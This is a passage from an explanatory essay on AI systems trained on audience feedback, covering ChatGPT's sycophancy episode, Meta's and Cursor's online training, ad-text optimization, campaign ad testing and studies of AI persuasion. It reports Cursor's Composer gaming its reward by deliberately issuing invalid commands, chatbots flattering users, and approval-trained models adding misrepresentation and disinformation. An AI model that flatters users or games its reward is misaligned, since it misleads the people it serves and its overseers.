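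Some of the trouble also predates the update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the New York Times investigation, traces one of the first signs to March. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

On the other side, users also helped expose the problem. The news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says in its subtitle that OpenAI withdrew the update after users reported the sycophancy, and OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up. Users therefore gave OpenAI two conflicting judgments. A thumbs-up applies to one reply, while a complaint can address the model's general behavior. Someone may enjoy a compliment on her business plan but think less of the chatbot when it praises every plan she describes.

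The sudden change probably also helped users notice the flattery, because they could remember how ChatGPT had talked the week before. If OpenAI had reached the same level of flattery in ten small steps, each A/B test would have compared two nearly identical versions, and users would have had less to notice. Complaints may therefore be a better safeguard against a bad update than against slow drift.

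OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, published by Digital Trends in October 2026, reports that the company has since retired GPT-4o and says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Independent researchers have also found that newer models are less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs. Developers can train a model not to do something that users reward, provided they notice the problem and accept some loss of user approval.

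### Return visits as a target

OpenAI's promise to look beyond immediate reactions does not settle what it should measure instead. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks. But it did pay attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* cites a report from The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the later stages of training. The aim was reportedly to get people to log in daily, and some employees objected. The Decoder connects this with the way ChatGPT often ends an answer by suggesting several further questions. If the report is right, the choice of training signal matters a great deal, because Meta's training on heart reactions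 produced fewer follow-up questions and more goodbyes.

Developers can use retention in two ways, which differ in how tightly they tie the model to its users. The first is to compare finished versions and keep the one that brings more people back. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an online essay, argues that retention and engagement are probably the main measures in such tests, because they are easier to record than whether people achieved their goals and more closely tied to quarterly earnings. Each comparison provides as little information as the test of two cereal boxes, but the effects can still accumulate if every test favours the version that people find harder to leave.

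The other way is to make retention part of the reward. A heart mostly reflects one reply, whereas a return visit next week may depend on every reply this week. A system trained on return visits could earn more reward by giving up some approval now to change what a person wants later, as in the example of Bob. Han and colleagues mention retention as a signal for future work, but they warn that long-term outcomes are much harder to model than hearts.

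In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) give the fullest public account of training for engagement. They developed the models behind AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mainly for entertainment and company. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025 and tested each for seven days on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight versions increased both the breadth of engagement (roughly, how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much they used them when they did). The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

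Even in this product, the main reward came from annotators rather than users' reactions. Annotators compared replies for how engaging they were, and the chat models trained mostly on a reward model fitted to those choices. Nie and colleagues also built models to predict users' reactions, but found them too easy to exploit as a direct target. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common, so the predictor favoured flattery. They also tended to rate the final answer rather than the clarifying questions before it, which favoured long replies over useful questions. The team ended up using two predictions only to help select training examples: whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether she would carry on chatting within ten minutes.

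Training the chatbot to score higher on the reward model did not always increase engagement. The reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on user traffic, but the depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent in the live test. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning. The result supports the view that a learned score tracks real users' reactions only within limits, although regular live tests let developers find those limits and correct the model.

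Recent data also made a large difference. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In a live test, the first copy achieved 10.6 per cent more depth than the second. A reward model fitted to judgments up to September 2024 correctly predicted 57 per cent of October's choices between replies in finished chats, while one that also had October's data predicted 72 per cent. The characters' replies and the mix of conversations were changing too, so these results do not show that anyone's taste had changed, but they give developers a strong reason to update often.

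### Products that retrain within hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its model much faster than this. The policy-gradient formula holds only for outputs from the current model, so each update makes the existing data slightly out of date. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company deals with this in Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, a suggestion scores 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if she rejects it, while showing nothing scores 0. A suggestion is therefore worth showing if she is more than 25 per cent likely to accept it.

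Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Given the same number of opportunities to make a suggestion, it would have only about 1 per cent more suggestions accepted, so it seems to have learned mainly when to show nothing.

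*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, a Cursor model that carries out longer coding tasks. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs automated tests and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.3 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1 per cent.

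Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when a task was likely to fail. Later, the model began asking questions to avoid making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the judges are real users trying to finish a job. This is convincing for code, since a programmer can usually see when the code doesn't work, but less so for a flattering chatbot, whose users may be pleased by behaviour that ought to worry them.

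The table shows how often the main products described here received new versions, and what their makers have not disclosed.

| Product | How users' reactions entered training | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | As a direct reward | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer, 2026 | As a direct reward | As little as 5 hours |
| Meta AI, trained on hearts | Through a pooled reward model | **Undisclosed** (one training iteration took 1 to 2 days) |
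| Meta's AI characters, 2024–25 | Mainly to help select training examples | About a month |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o, 2024–25 | As one of several rewards, with an **undisclosed** weight | About ten weeks between major updates |
| Character.AI and Replika | **Undisclosed** | **Undisclosed** |

The ten-week figure is an average based on OpenAI's count of five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in slightly less than a year. GitHub's Copilot also suggests edits, and GitHub mentions several major updates to that feature since its launch in February 2025. Jain describes Cursor's pace as unusual and says most other providers release a new model only every few months.

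Among these products, the models with the fastest training loops probably have the least influence on their judges. Composer is unlikely to change a programmer's wish for code that works. Meta's characters have more opportunity to change what people enjoy in a conversation, but Meta updated them about once a month, and annotators supplied most of the reward. This pattern may not hold for other companion apps. Nie and colleagues describe the methods behind Character.AI and Replika as opaque, so outsiders cannot tell whether either service combines strong influence with rapid updates.

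### Memory and the individual user

A chatbot can also adapt to one person without retraining. If the woman who wants to eat better tells ChatGPT that she hates lectures about sugar, the system can save a note and add it to the text the model reads before later replies. She may then hear less about sugar the next day, although the model's parameters are the same for everyone.

ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalization at OpenAI, compares the first version to a notebook in which users could write things down. According to an update to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), from June 2025 even free users began to get answers that drew on their recent conversations, while paying users got a longer-term version. Users can turn these features off.

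The notes can describe how a person judges answers as well as what she likes. The software developer Simon Willison published parts of the profile that ChatGPT had built from his conversations. It included a note that he tends to confirm accuracy by asking for recalculations, alternative sources or ways to test an answer. A model could use this to check its work more carefully for him, or only to make its answers look better checked.

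*ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, 2026) cites a study reported by the magazine Futurism. ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of the memories in the study without the user asking, and 52 per cent contained psychological insights about the user.

Memory could supply information about individual users that a pooled reward model lacks. A model trained on many people's ratings can learn that anxious users rate reassurance highly, and memory can record which users are anxious. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the model had to pick up such cues from the user's background notes or the current conversation, whereas memory carries them from one conversation to the next. Memory also works faster than training, because a new note can affect the next reply, while a change to the model's parameters may take weeks to reach users.

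Saving a memory about a user does not by itself optimize anything. Memory tightens the loop between optimizer and evaluator if training rewards the model for using what it has saved to win approval. OpenAI listed changes to memory among the possible causes of the April 2025 sycophancy problem, but did not explain whether the reward signals took users' memories into account. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

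Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations, an approach between one model for everybody and notes on each user. Each version would learn from the people who work at that organization. In a firm with 50 programmers who contribute equally, each would supply 2 per cent of the judgments, a far larger share than any user has in a pool of a million conversations. Most of the same programmers would also be back at work the next morning.

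## Advertising and campaigns that learn from their audiences

Cursor trains its models on what programmers accept, and a firm can similarly train a copywriting model on what shoppers click. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta did this for businesses that advertise on Facebook. They cite a forecast that online advertising would bring in $513 billion in 2025, or 63 per cent of the world's advertising revenue, so the method could spread through most of the industry.

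### Training on clicks

Facebook's advertising software includes a tool that rewrites adverts. If a bookshop owner types a line inviting people to spend the weekend with a new book, a language model suggests other versions. She can use up to five versions, edit the suggestions or ignore them, and Meta's delivery system then favours the ones that perform best. At its launch in November 2023, the tool ran on a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to imitate selected adverts. This training taught the model how a good advert reads, but not which adverts people clicked.

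Jiang and colleagues added that information. Many advertisers had already tested several texts of their own for a single advert while leaving the picture, title and target audience alone. The researchers took texts that had appeared at least 2,000 times, compared their click-through rates (the share of showings that led to a click) and marked the text with the higher rate as preferred. This gave them about 7 million pairs. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the pairs, as in ordinary RLHF, and trained the imitation model to maximize

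$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \alpha\,\text{length}(y)$$

The first two terms are the standard objective. The third penalizes the model for every token, because it otherwise tended to write too much. Even so, prolonged training made the text repetitive or irrelevant as the model exploited flaws in the reward model. The researchers therefore used a second reward model, fitted to different data, and a small number of human comparisons to choose the version they named AdLlama.

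In effect, thousands of people rated each text, whereas an ordinary RLHF comparison often comes from one rater. The combined ratings were still noisy, and the reward model picked the better text in only about 57 per cent of new pairs. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent and each appears 2,000 times, the better text will record the higher rate only about 64 per cent of the time. Even a perfect judge of adverts would therefore often disagree with the label.

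Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks from February 2024, randomly giving 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 advert variations. AdLlama raised their click-through rates by 6.7 per cent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent of showings. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 3 per cent of the time (p = 0.0296). The size of the effect is less clear than its direction, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from less than 1 per cent to about 13 per cent, and a simpler comparison that ignores the advertisers' past records gives a gain of 13 per cent.

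The 6.7 per cent gain may understate how much training improved the text, because it covers all the adverts in the test that asked for an immediate response, including those whose owners ignored the suggestions. Only about a quarter of the advertisers had used AI-written text in the months before the test. But advertisers with AdLlama made 18.5 per cent more variations, so some of the gain may have come from giving Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from rather than from better writing.

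Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a reliable signal. People also click out of curiosity, so a click is weak evidence of a sale and even weaker evidence of a changed preference. A woman who wants to eat better may click on an advert for plain oats because its new wording mentions sugar, which she already cared about. The test counted clicks, showings, adverts and variations, so it could not show whether the adverts were accurate or whether anyone came to want something new.

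AdLlama's feedback loop was also slower than Cursor's. It learned once, from old records of human-written adverts, and Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of its own adverts back into training as a next step. The reward model scored each text without information about who would see it, and a person had to approve each version before it ran. None of these limits is inherent to advertising. Meta could retrain the model weekly, add information about the audience and let the software publish adverts without human approval.

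Even then, training a copywriting model would change what a cereal maker says about its cereal but not the cereal itself, whereas training a chatbot changes the answer the user came for.

### Gains and harms in Moloch's Bargain

AdLlama's test, which used real people, did not measure harm. El and Zou did measure it in *Moloch's Bargain*, using audiences that were nearly all simulated. They trained each of their two models by two methods. The simple method used only the audience's choices, and the richer method also used its stated thoughts.

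For each of three tasks, the paper's abstract reports a gain alongside one or more harms, but its tables show that these figures do not always come from the same training run.

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Harm in the abstract | Harm in the run that produced the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% (Llama, simple) | Misrepresentation +14.0% (Llama, richer) | Misrepresentation +5.7% |
| Elections | 4.9% (Llama, richer) | Disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5% (Qwen, simple) | Disinformation +26.2%, populism +8.5% |
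| Social media | 7.5% (Qwen, richer) | Disinformation +188.6%, encouragement of harm +16.3% (Qwen, richer) | The same figures |

The 6.3 per cent gain in the first row means that simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's in 56.3 per cent of contests, not that sales grew by 6.3 per cent.

With the simple method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 57 per cent, but the model won only 50.08 per cent of its contests, so it became less honest and gained almost nothing. The 57 per cent rise reflects small numbers, from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent of pitches, or from about 9 to about 15 in a set of 1,024.

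On social media, Llama became more popular while its disinformation fell, by 14.7 per cent with the simple method and 28.9 per cent with the richer one. Before training, 7.8 per cent of Llama's posts contained disinformation, compared with 1.7 per cent of Qwen's. After the richer training, the two models were much closer, at 5.5 and 4.8 per cent. This may be because training drew both models towards a style that this audience liked, with more invention than Qwen's original posts and less than Llama's.

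El and Zou counted a message as disinformation if another AI model judged that it contained a number or statistic missing from its source. This included a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but not false claims without numbers. In the sales task, they classed it as misrepresentation when a trained model described a watch case as silicone, because the product description named no material. They had instructed the models to stay faithful to their sources.

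El and Zou then repeated the experiment, replacing the simulated people who had short life stories with ones described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The trained models again won more contests. Populism rose by 19 per cent on average and misrepresentation by 18 per cent, but disinformation in the election task did not change on average and encouragement of harm fell slightly. Competition for approval seems to reward exaggeration fairly generally, while the other harms depend more on the audience.

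The best evidence that any of this carries over to people is still the test in which human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2 per cent of the time. Between them, the 38 participants judged descriptions of 49 products. El and Zou calculated statistical significance as if every choice were independent, but each person made many choices, so the result is less certain than their p-value suggests. The participants did not buy anything and could not compare the descriptions with the products. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalize an invented claim, which would weaken the incentive to make one.

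### What campaigns gain by testing their adverts

Political campaigns more often select adverts than train a model to write them. They make several, show each to a random group of people and broadcast the most persuasive one. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 of these experiments, which tested 617 adverts on about 500,000 respondents. Fifty-one Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran them in the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The dataset includes every such experiment from one testing company, Swayable, so nobody could have left out the disappointing ones.

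Each respondent watched either a campaign advert or an unrelated public service video, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The average advert moved this rating by 2.3 points out of 100 in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

How much a campaign can gain by testing adverts depends on how much they differ in effectiveness. Even identical adverts would produce different results by chance, because only a few hundred people see each one. Hewitt and colleagues therefore estimated how much variation chance would produce and attributed the rest to real differences. The estimated standard deviation of the adverts' true effects was 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points in the three sets of elections. The article's text gave the first figure as 1.5, but *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects it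 to match the article's table.

If true effects follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and each test measures an advert's effect with a standard error of $s$, the advert that wins a test of $k$ adverts has an expected true effect of

$$\mu + m_k\,\tau \cdot \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}}$$

Here $m_k$ is the average amount by which the best of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve exceeds the mean. It is 1.27 for six adverts and 2.51 for a hundred. The fraction at the end accounts for the loss from an imperfect test, which sometimes picks an advert that scored well by luck. The last three columns of the table apply the formula to the estimates by Hewitt and colleagues, with an invented standard error of half a point for the imperfect test.

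| Elections | Average advert | Spread ($\tau$) | Best of 6, imperfect test | Best of 6, perfect test | Best of 100, perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

In the presidential race, a campaign that made a hundred adverts and tested them perfectly would only double the effect of an average advert. Half of that improvement would come from the first six. With the imperfect test, the presidential campaign loses half of its gain from six adverts, but the 2018 campaigns lose little, because the true differences between their adverts are larger and so easier to detect.

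Campaigns would need fewer tests if they could predict which adverts would work best, but Hewitt and colleagues found few reliable rules. They tested whether adverts worked better when they had certain features, such as attacking an opponent, stating facts, stirring anger or enthusiasm, or using ordinary people as speakers. Only one of 39 patterns held in every set of elections in which they tested it: pushier adverts improved people's opinion of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, although the same was not true of how people planned to vote. Together, the main features explained 39 per cent of the variation in effects on vote choice in the 2020 races below the presidency, but none of it in the presidential race.

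This problem affects training as well as selection. A reward model fitted to one election's adverts might learn what worked in that election and mislead a campaign in the next. Campaigns also have little data to train on. With about four adverts per experiment, the Swayable archive contains on the order of a thousand direct comparisons, while AdLlama's reward model was trained on 7 million.

Training could still raise the average quality of the adverts that go into the test, which a single round of selection cannot do. Campaigns already do this by hand. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, an article on Swayable's website, Packer says that clients often reach the top tenth of adverts by testing, refining and testing again. Each new round can start from the last one's winner, so the limits in the table apply only to a single round.

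### From a survey to an election

Hewitt and colleagues estimate that an advert's effect is roughly a hundred times smaller on television than in surveys. In the 2020 races below the presidency, seeing an advert in a survey moved support by about 1.5 percentage points when they counted each answer as for or against the candidate. They estimate that one showing on television moved vote share by about 0.015 points.

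They derived the second figure from an estimate by other political scientists that television advertising costs a campaign about $200 per net vote. If showing an advert to one voter costs six cents, $200 pays for about 3,300 showings. One net vote from 3,300 showings moves the margin between two candidates by 0.03 points, so one candidate's share rises by 0.015 points.

Most of the shrinkage is easy to explain. Survey respondents answer right after watching the advert, while television viewers may have left the room, will probably see the other side's adverts, and vote days or weeks later.

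The calculation assumes that every advert's effect shrinks by the same proportion. As far as Hewitt and colleagues know, nobody has tested this, because it would require large field experiments on many adverts. If a shocking advert scores well in a survey but its effect fades within a week, while a duller advert's effect lasts, a campaign that relies on survey tests will choose the wrong one. It would optimize for immediate reactions, as OpenAI did when it gave users' ratings more weight.

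Under that assumption, testing is still worth the money. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns that paid $15,000 to make each advert and $2.50 for each survey respondent. The best strategy was to spend 10 to 13 per cent of the media budget on testing. This gained a campaign with $1 million about 1,600 votes on top of the 5,000 its advertising would otherwise have won. A campaign with $5 million gained about 15,200 on top of 25,000. Five times the money brought almost ten times as many extra votes, because the richer campaign could both test more and show the advert that tested best more often. Tiny effects on each viewer can thus decide a close race, and a better optimizer mostly helps the campaigns that can already afford to reach the most people.

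### The 2026 midterm campaigns

Testing has become routine in competitive US races, at least on the Democratic side. Swayable tested adverts in 20 per cent of the closest House races in 2018 and 56 per cent in 2022. Packer says that by 2025 the company was running tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts. Swayable has an interest in looking indispensable, but the claim fits the growth in the earlier figures.

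Packer also insists that testing cannot determine what a campaign should stand for, and that campaigns should use it only to help express what they already believe. If campaigns follow this advice, the optimizer determines the wording of the message while politicians decide the programme.

It is much harder to tell whether campaigns in the 2026 midterms have gone further and trained language models on voters' reactions. Hewitt and colleagues note that campaigns and parties keep most of their experiments private. A campaign with a successful model would have good reason to keep it private too.

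A lack of computing power would not stop campaigns, since each of El and Zou's training runs took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor. AI companies' rules offer some protection. OpenAI's fine-tuning service refused El and Zou's election job, though it accepted the sales and social media versions. A campaign could avoid that check by training an openly available model, such as Qwen or Llama, both of which El and Zou used. Good data on voters are harder to get than computing power. Simulated voters could replace those data cheaply, but El and Zou tested only sales pitches on real people, so they did not show that a speech tuned to simulated voters would win over real ones.

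### Adverts inside the chatbot

When the woman who wants to eat better asks ChatGPT about breakfast, she may now see an advert in the same window as the answer. OpenAI launched these adverts in February 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, they were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counts 83 countries rather than 89, and puts the number of advertisers in late August at only 20,000. The adverts appear only on the Free and Go plans, not on the more expensive ones.

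A language model also helps choose which adverts a ChatGPT user sees. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom model that interprets what a user wants from several turns of conversation, runs auctions and places the adverts. A search for "healthy cereal" shows only that she wants healthy cereal, but six messages may also show that she has children, shops on a tight budget and gives up on diets after two weeks. The system can therefore distinguish her from other users at high resolution without any record of her past conversations.

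Feedback on how adverts perform is improving too. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more ways to measure what adverts achieve. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*, businesses can send data on purchases and other results back to the advertising system. OpenAI is also testing comparisons between regions to estimate how many sales an advert caused. It reports lower costs of finding customers in early trials for brands including WeightWatchers, although it sells the advertising and so has an incentive to publicize successes.

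Shapiro and colleagues suspected that managers may not know when their television advertising loses money. Purchase data and regional tests can help them find out. An advertiser that quickly learns which adverts caused sales can stop wasting money on the others. This tightens its feedback loop even if no single advert becomes more persuasive.

OpenAI says it labels adverts clearly, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence what the chatbot says. It has also designed controls to keep adverts out of sensitive conversations and those with emotionally vulnerable users. If these rules work, a cereal maker cannot buy a recommendation in an answer, and users see the results of two optimizers in the same chat window. One trains the chatbot partly on users' approval, and the other selects adverts that bring results for the businesses paying for them.

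The separation does not remove every commercial influence on the answers. A company that earns money from adverts can show more of them when people have more conversations, so it has a reason to favour a chatbot that people return to, even if the answers never mention an advertiser.

Sponsored agents could make advertising even more like chatbot training. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI introduced AI tools for advertisers and began testing business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers. A cereal maker's agent could reply when the woman objects that the cereal contains too much sugar, which an ordinary advert cannot do. If the firm then trained the agent on which conversations ended in a sale, its advertising would learn from whole exchanges with customers, much as a chatbot does, but with purchases in place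 of thumbs-up ratings.

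## How strongly trained models persuade and what tailoring adds

A cereal maker's agent might persuade the woman because the underlying model argues well, because the firm trained it on conversations that ended in a sale, or because it knows that she shops on a tight budget. If general ability accounts for most of the persuasion, any firm or party can rent it, and learning from an audience adds little. The tighter-loop position holds only if persuasion training, or fitting the message to the person, adds a good deal more.

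### Larger models and models told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, found that the most advanced language models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and greater size stops helping once a model does both reliably.

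Model size matters somewhat more in conversation. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. In these, 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and were compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models given ten times as much computing power in their first stage of training were 1.6 points more persuasive on average. But OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, which was probably the same size. OpenAI had changed the later training, but the study cannot show whether the company meant to make the model more persuasive.

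A capable model may also persuade very little unless instructed to. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for one side moved people towards it. The same models had no detectable effect when they merely discussed the topic, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided would matter. This result may not hold everywhere, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which ordinary exchanges with chatbots shifted political views.

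The pattern is similar in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one product in five was sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one 20 per cent of the time. They picked one 22 per cent of the time when a search page gave those products better placement, and 27 per cent when a chatbot did. When the chatbot actively argued for the sponsored products, the figure was 61 per cent, and it was still 56 per cent when the researchers labelled the products and warned people in advance. Moving from a search page to a chat therefore added about 4 points, and active persuasion added another 34. If OpenAI's rule that adverts may not influence ChatGPT's answers works, it prevents this active persuasion, which had the larger effect.

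An instruction to persuade takes one sentence and requires no feedback from anyone. Training has to add something beyond that.

### Training on changed minds

For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model that predicts how far a reply will change someone's opinion, rather than whether a rater will prefer it. It learned to make this prediction from the conversation so far, using 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people. At each turn, the persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is selection and not RLHF, because the persuading model's parameters stayed the same. Earlier participants' reactions still determined which replies later participants read.

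The researchers also tried simple imitation, training models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table compares these methods with other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in first-stage training | 1.6 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, Llama models | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Selection by the reward model, Llama models | 2.3 |
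| Selection by the reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Information about the individual | 0.4 |

Selection raised the persuasive effect of the smallest Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 to about 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is good evidence for the tighter-loop position, because data on people's reactions increased the effect by about half in a model small enough for a modest campaign to run.

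The commercial models gained much less, and nothing in one of the two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from. Campaigns that test adverts face the same limit. The researchers also made each model keep to one assigned strategy throughout a conversation, and they expect selecting across strategies to work better. Training a model's parameters against this reward model, as RLHF does, might produce larger gains, but they did not try it.

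The gains came with some loss of accuracy. Across all the experiments, automated fact-checking, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. Selection by the reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to use facts and evidence lowered accuracy more. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of the claims by the March 2025 GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations moved people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed, and almost 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

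False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. More likely, a model that packs more claims into a conversation also makes more mistakes. Rewarding the model for changing minds does not train it to correct those mistakes.

### Expert humans and the pace of conversation

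In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether a person or a machine was writing. The AI models shifted attitudes on British policy questions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen crowdworkers did, 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The models beat the debaters even though the debaters had helped to choose the issues and had spent about eight paid hours researching them.

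Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how well each of their conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

That gap disappeared when the researchers held the AI to a debater's message length and pace. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits in place, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

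Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far people's views moved. The number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation. The researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so they cannot be sure that the number of claims caused the difference.

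Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found conflicting evidence. They told some chatbots to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, and told others only to persuade. Overall, the instruction to use facts made no difference. It slightly helped Anthropic's Claude but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 to 11 percentage points. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive, but those that urged people to act were more persuasive. The quantity of information could therefore plausibly explain much of the AI's advantage, but probably not for every model.

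If the explanation is right, persuasive strength is less closely linked to a tight loop between optimizer and evaluator. A machine can produce 37 claims in a few minutes because it writes quickly, whether or not anyone has trained it on an audience's reactions.

The 2026 paper also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then donate any part of the bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

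The paper describes this as more than three times as effective, while a June 2026 version put it at nearly three times. The multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The canvassers also had to type, without the voice, face or physical presence that might help them on a doorstep.

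Persuading people to act may require different training from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI increased the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. People's sense of having learned something was associated with changes in attitude but not with action. A reward model fitted to opinions might therefore help a campaign change opinions without gaining it any signatures. Similarly, a cereal maker that wanted sales would have to train its model on sales.

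### What a short profile adds

Using information about the individual increased persuasion by only 0.4 points (interval 0.2 to 0.6) in the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: adding the information to the model's instructions, training the model on conversations that included it, and giving it to the reward model. The simplest version used the participant's initial rating and written reasons. The others added nine facts, including age, education, party and trust in AI. No method increased persuasion by as much as one point in any experiment.

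This measures only the value of having a file on someone, because a model without the file could still adapt to what the person wrote. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering each person's objections, and some from having room for more arguments.

Other experiments disagree about how much tailoring helps.

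| Experiment | How it tailored | Result |
|---|---|---|
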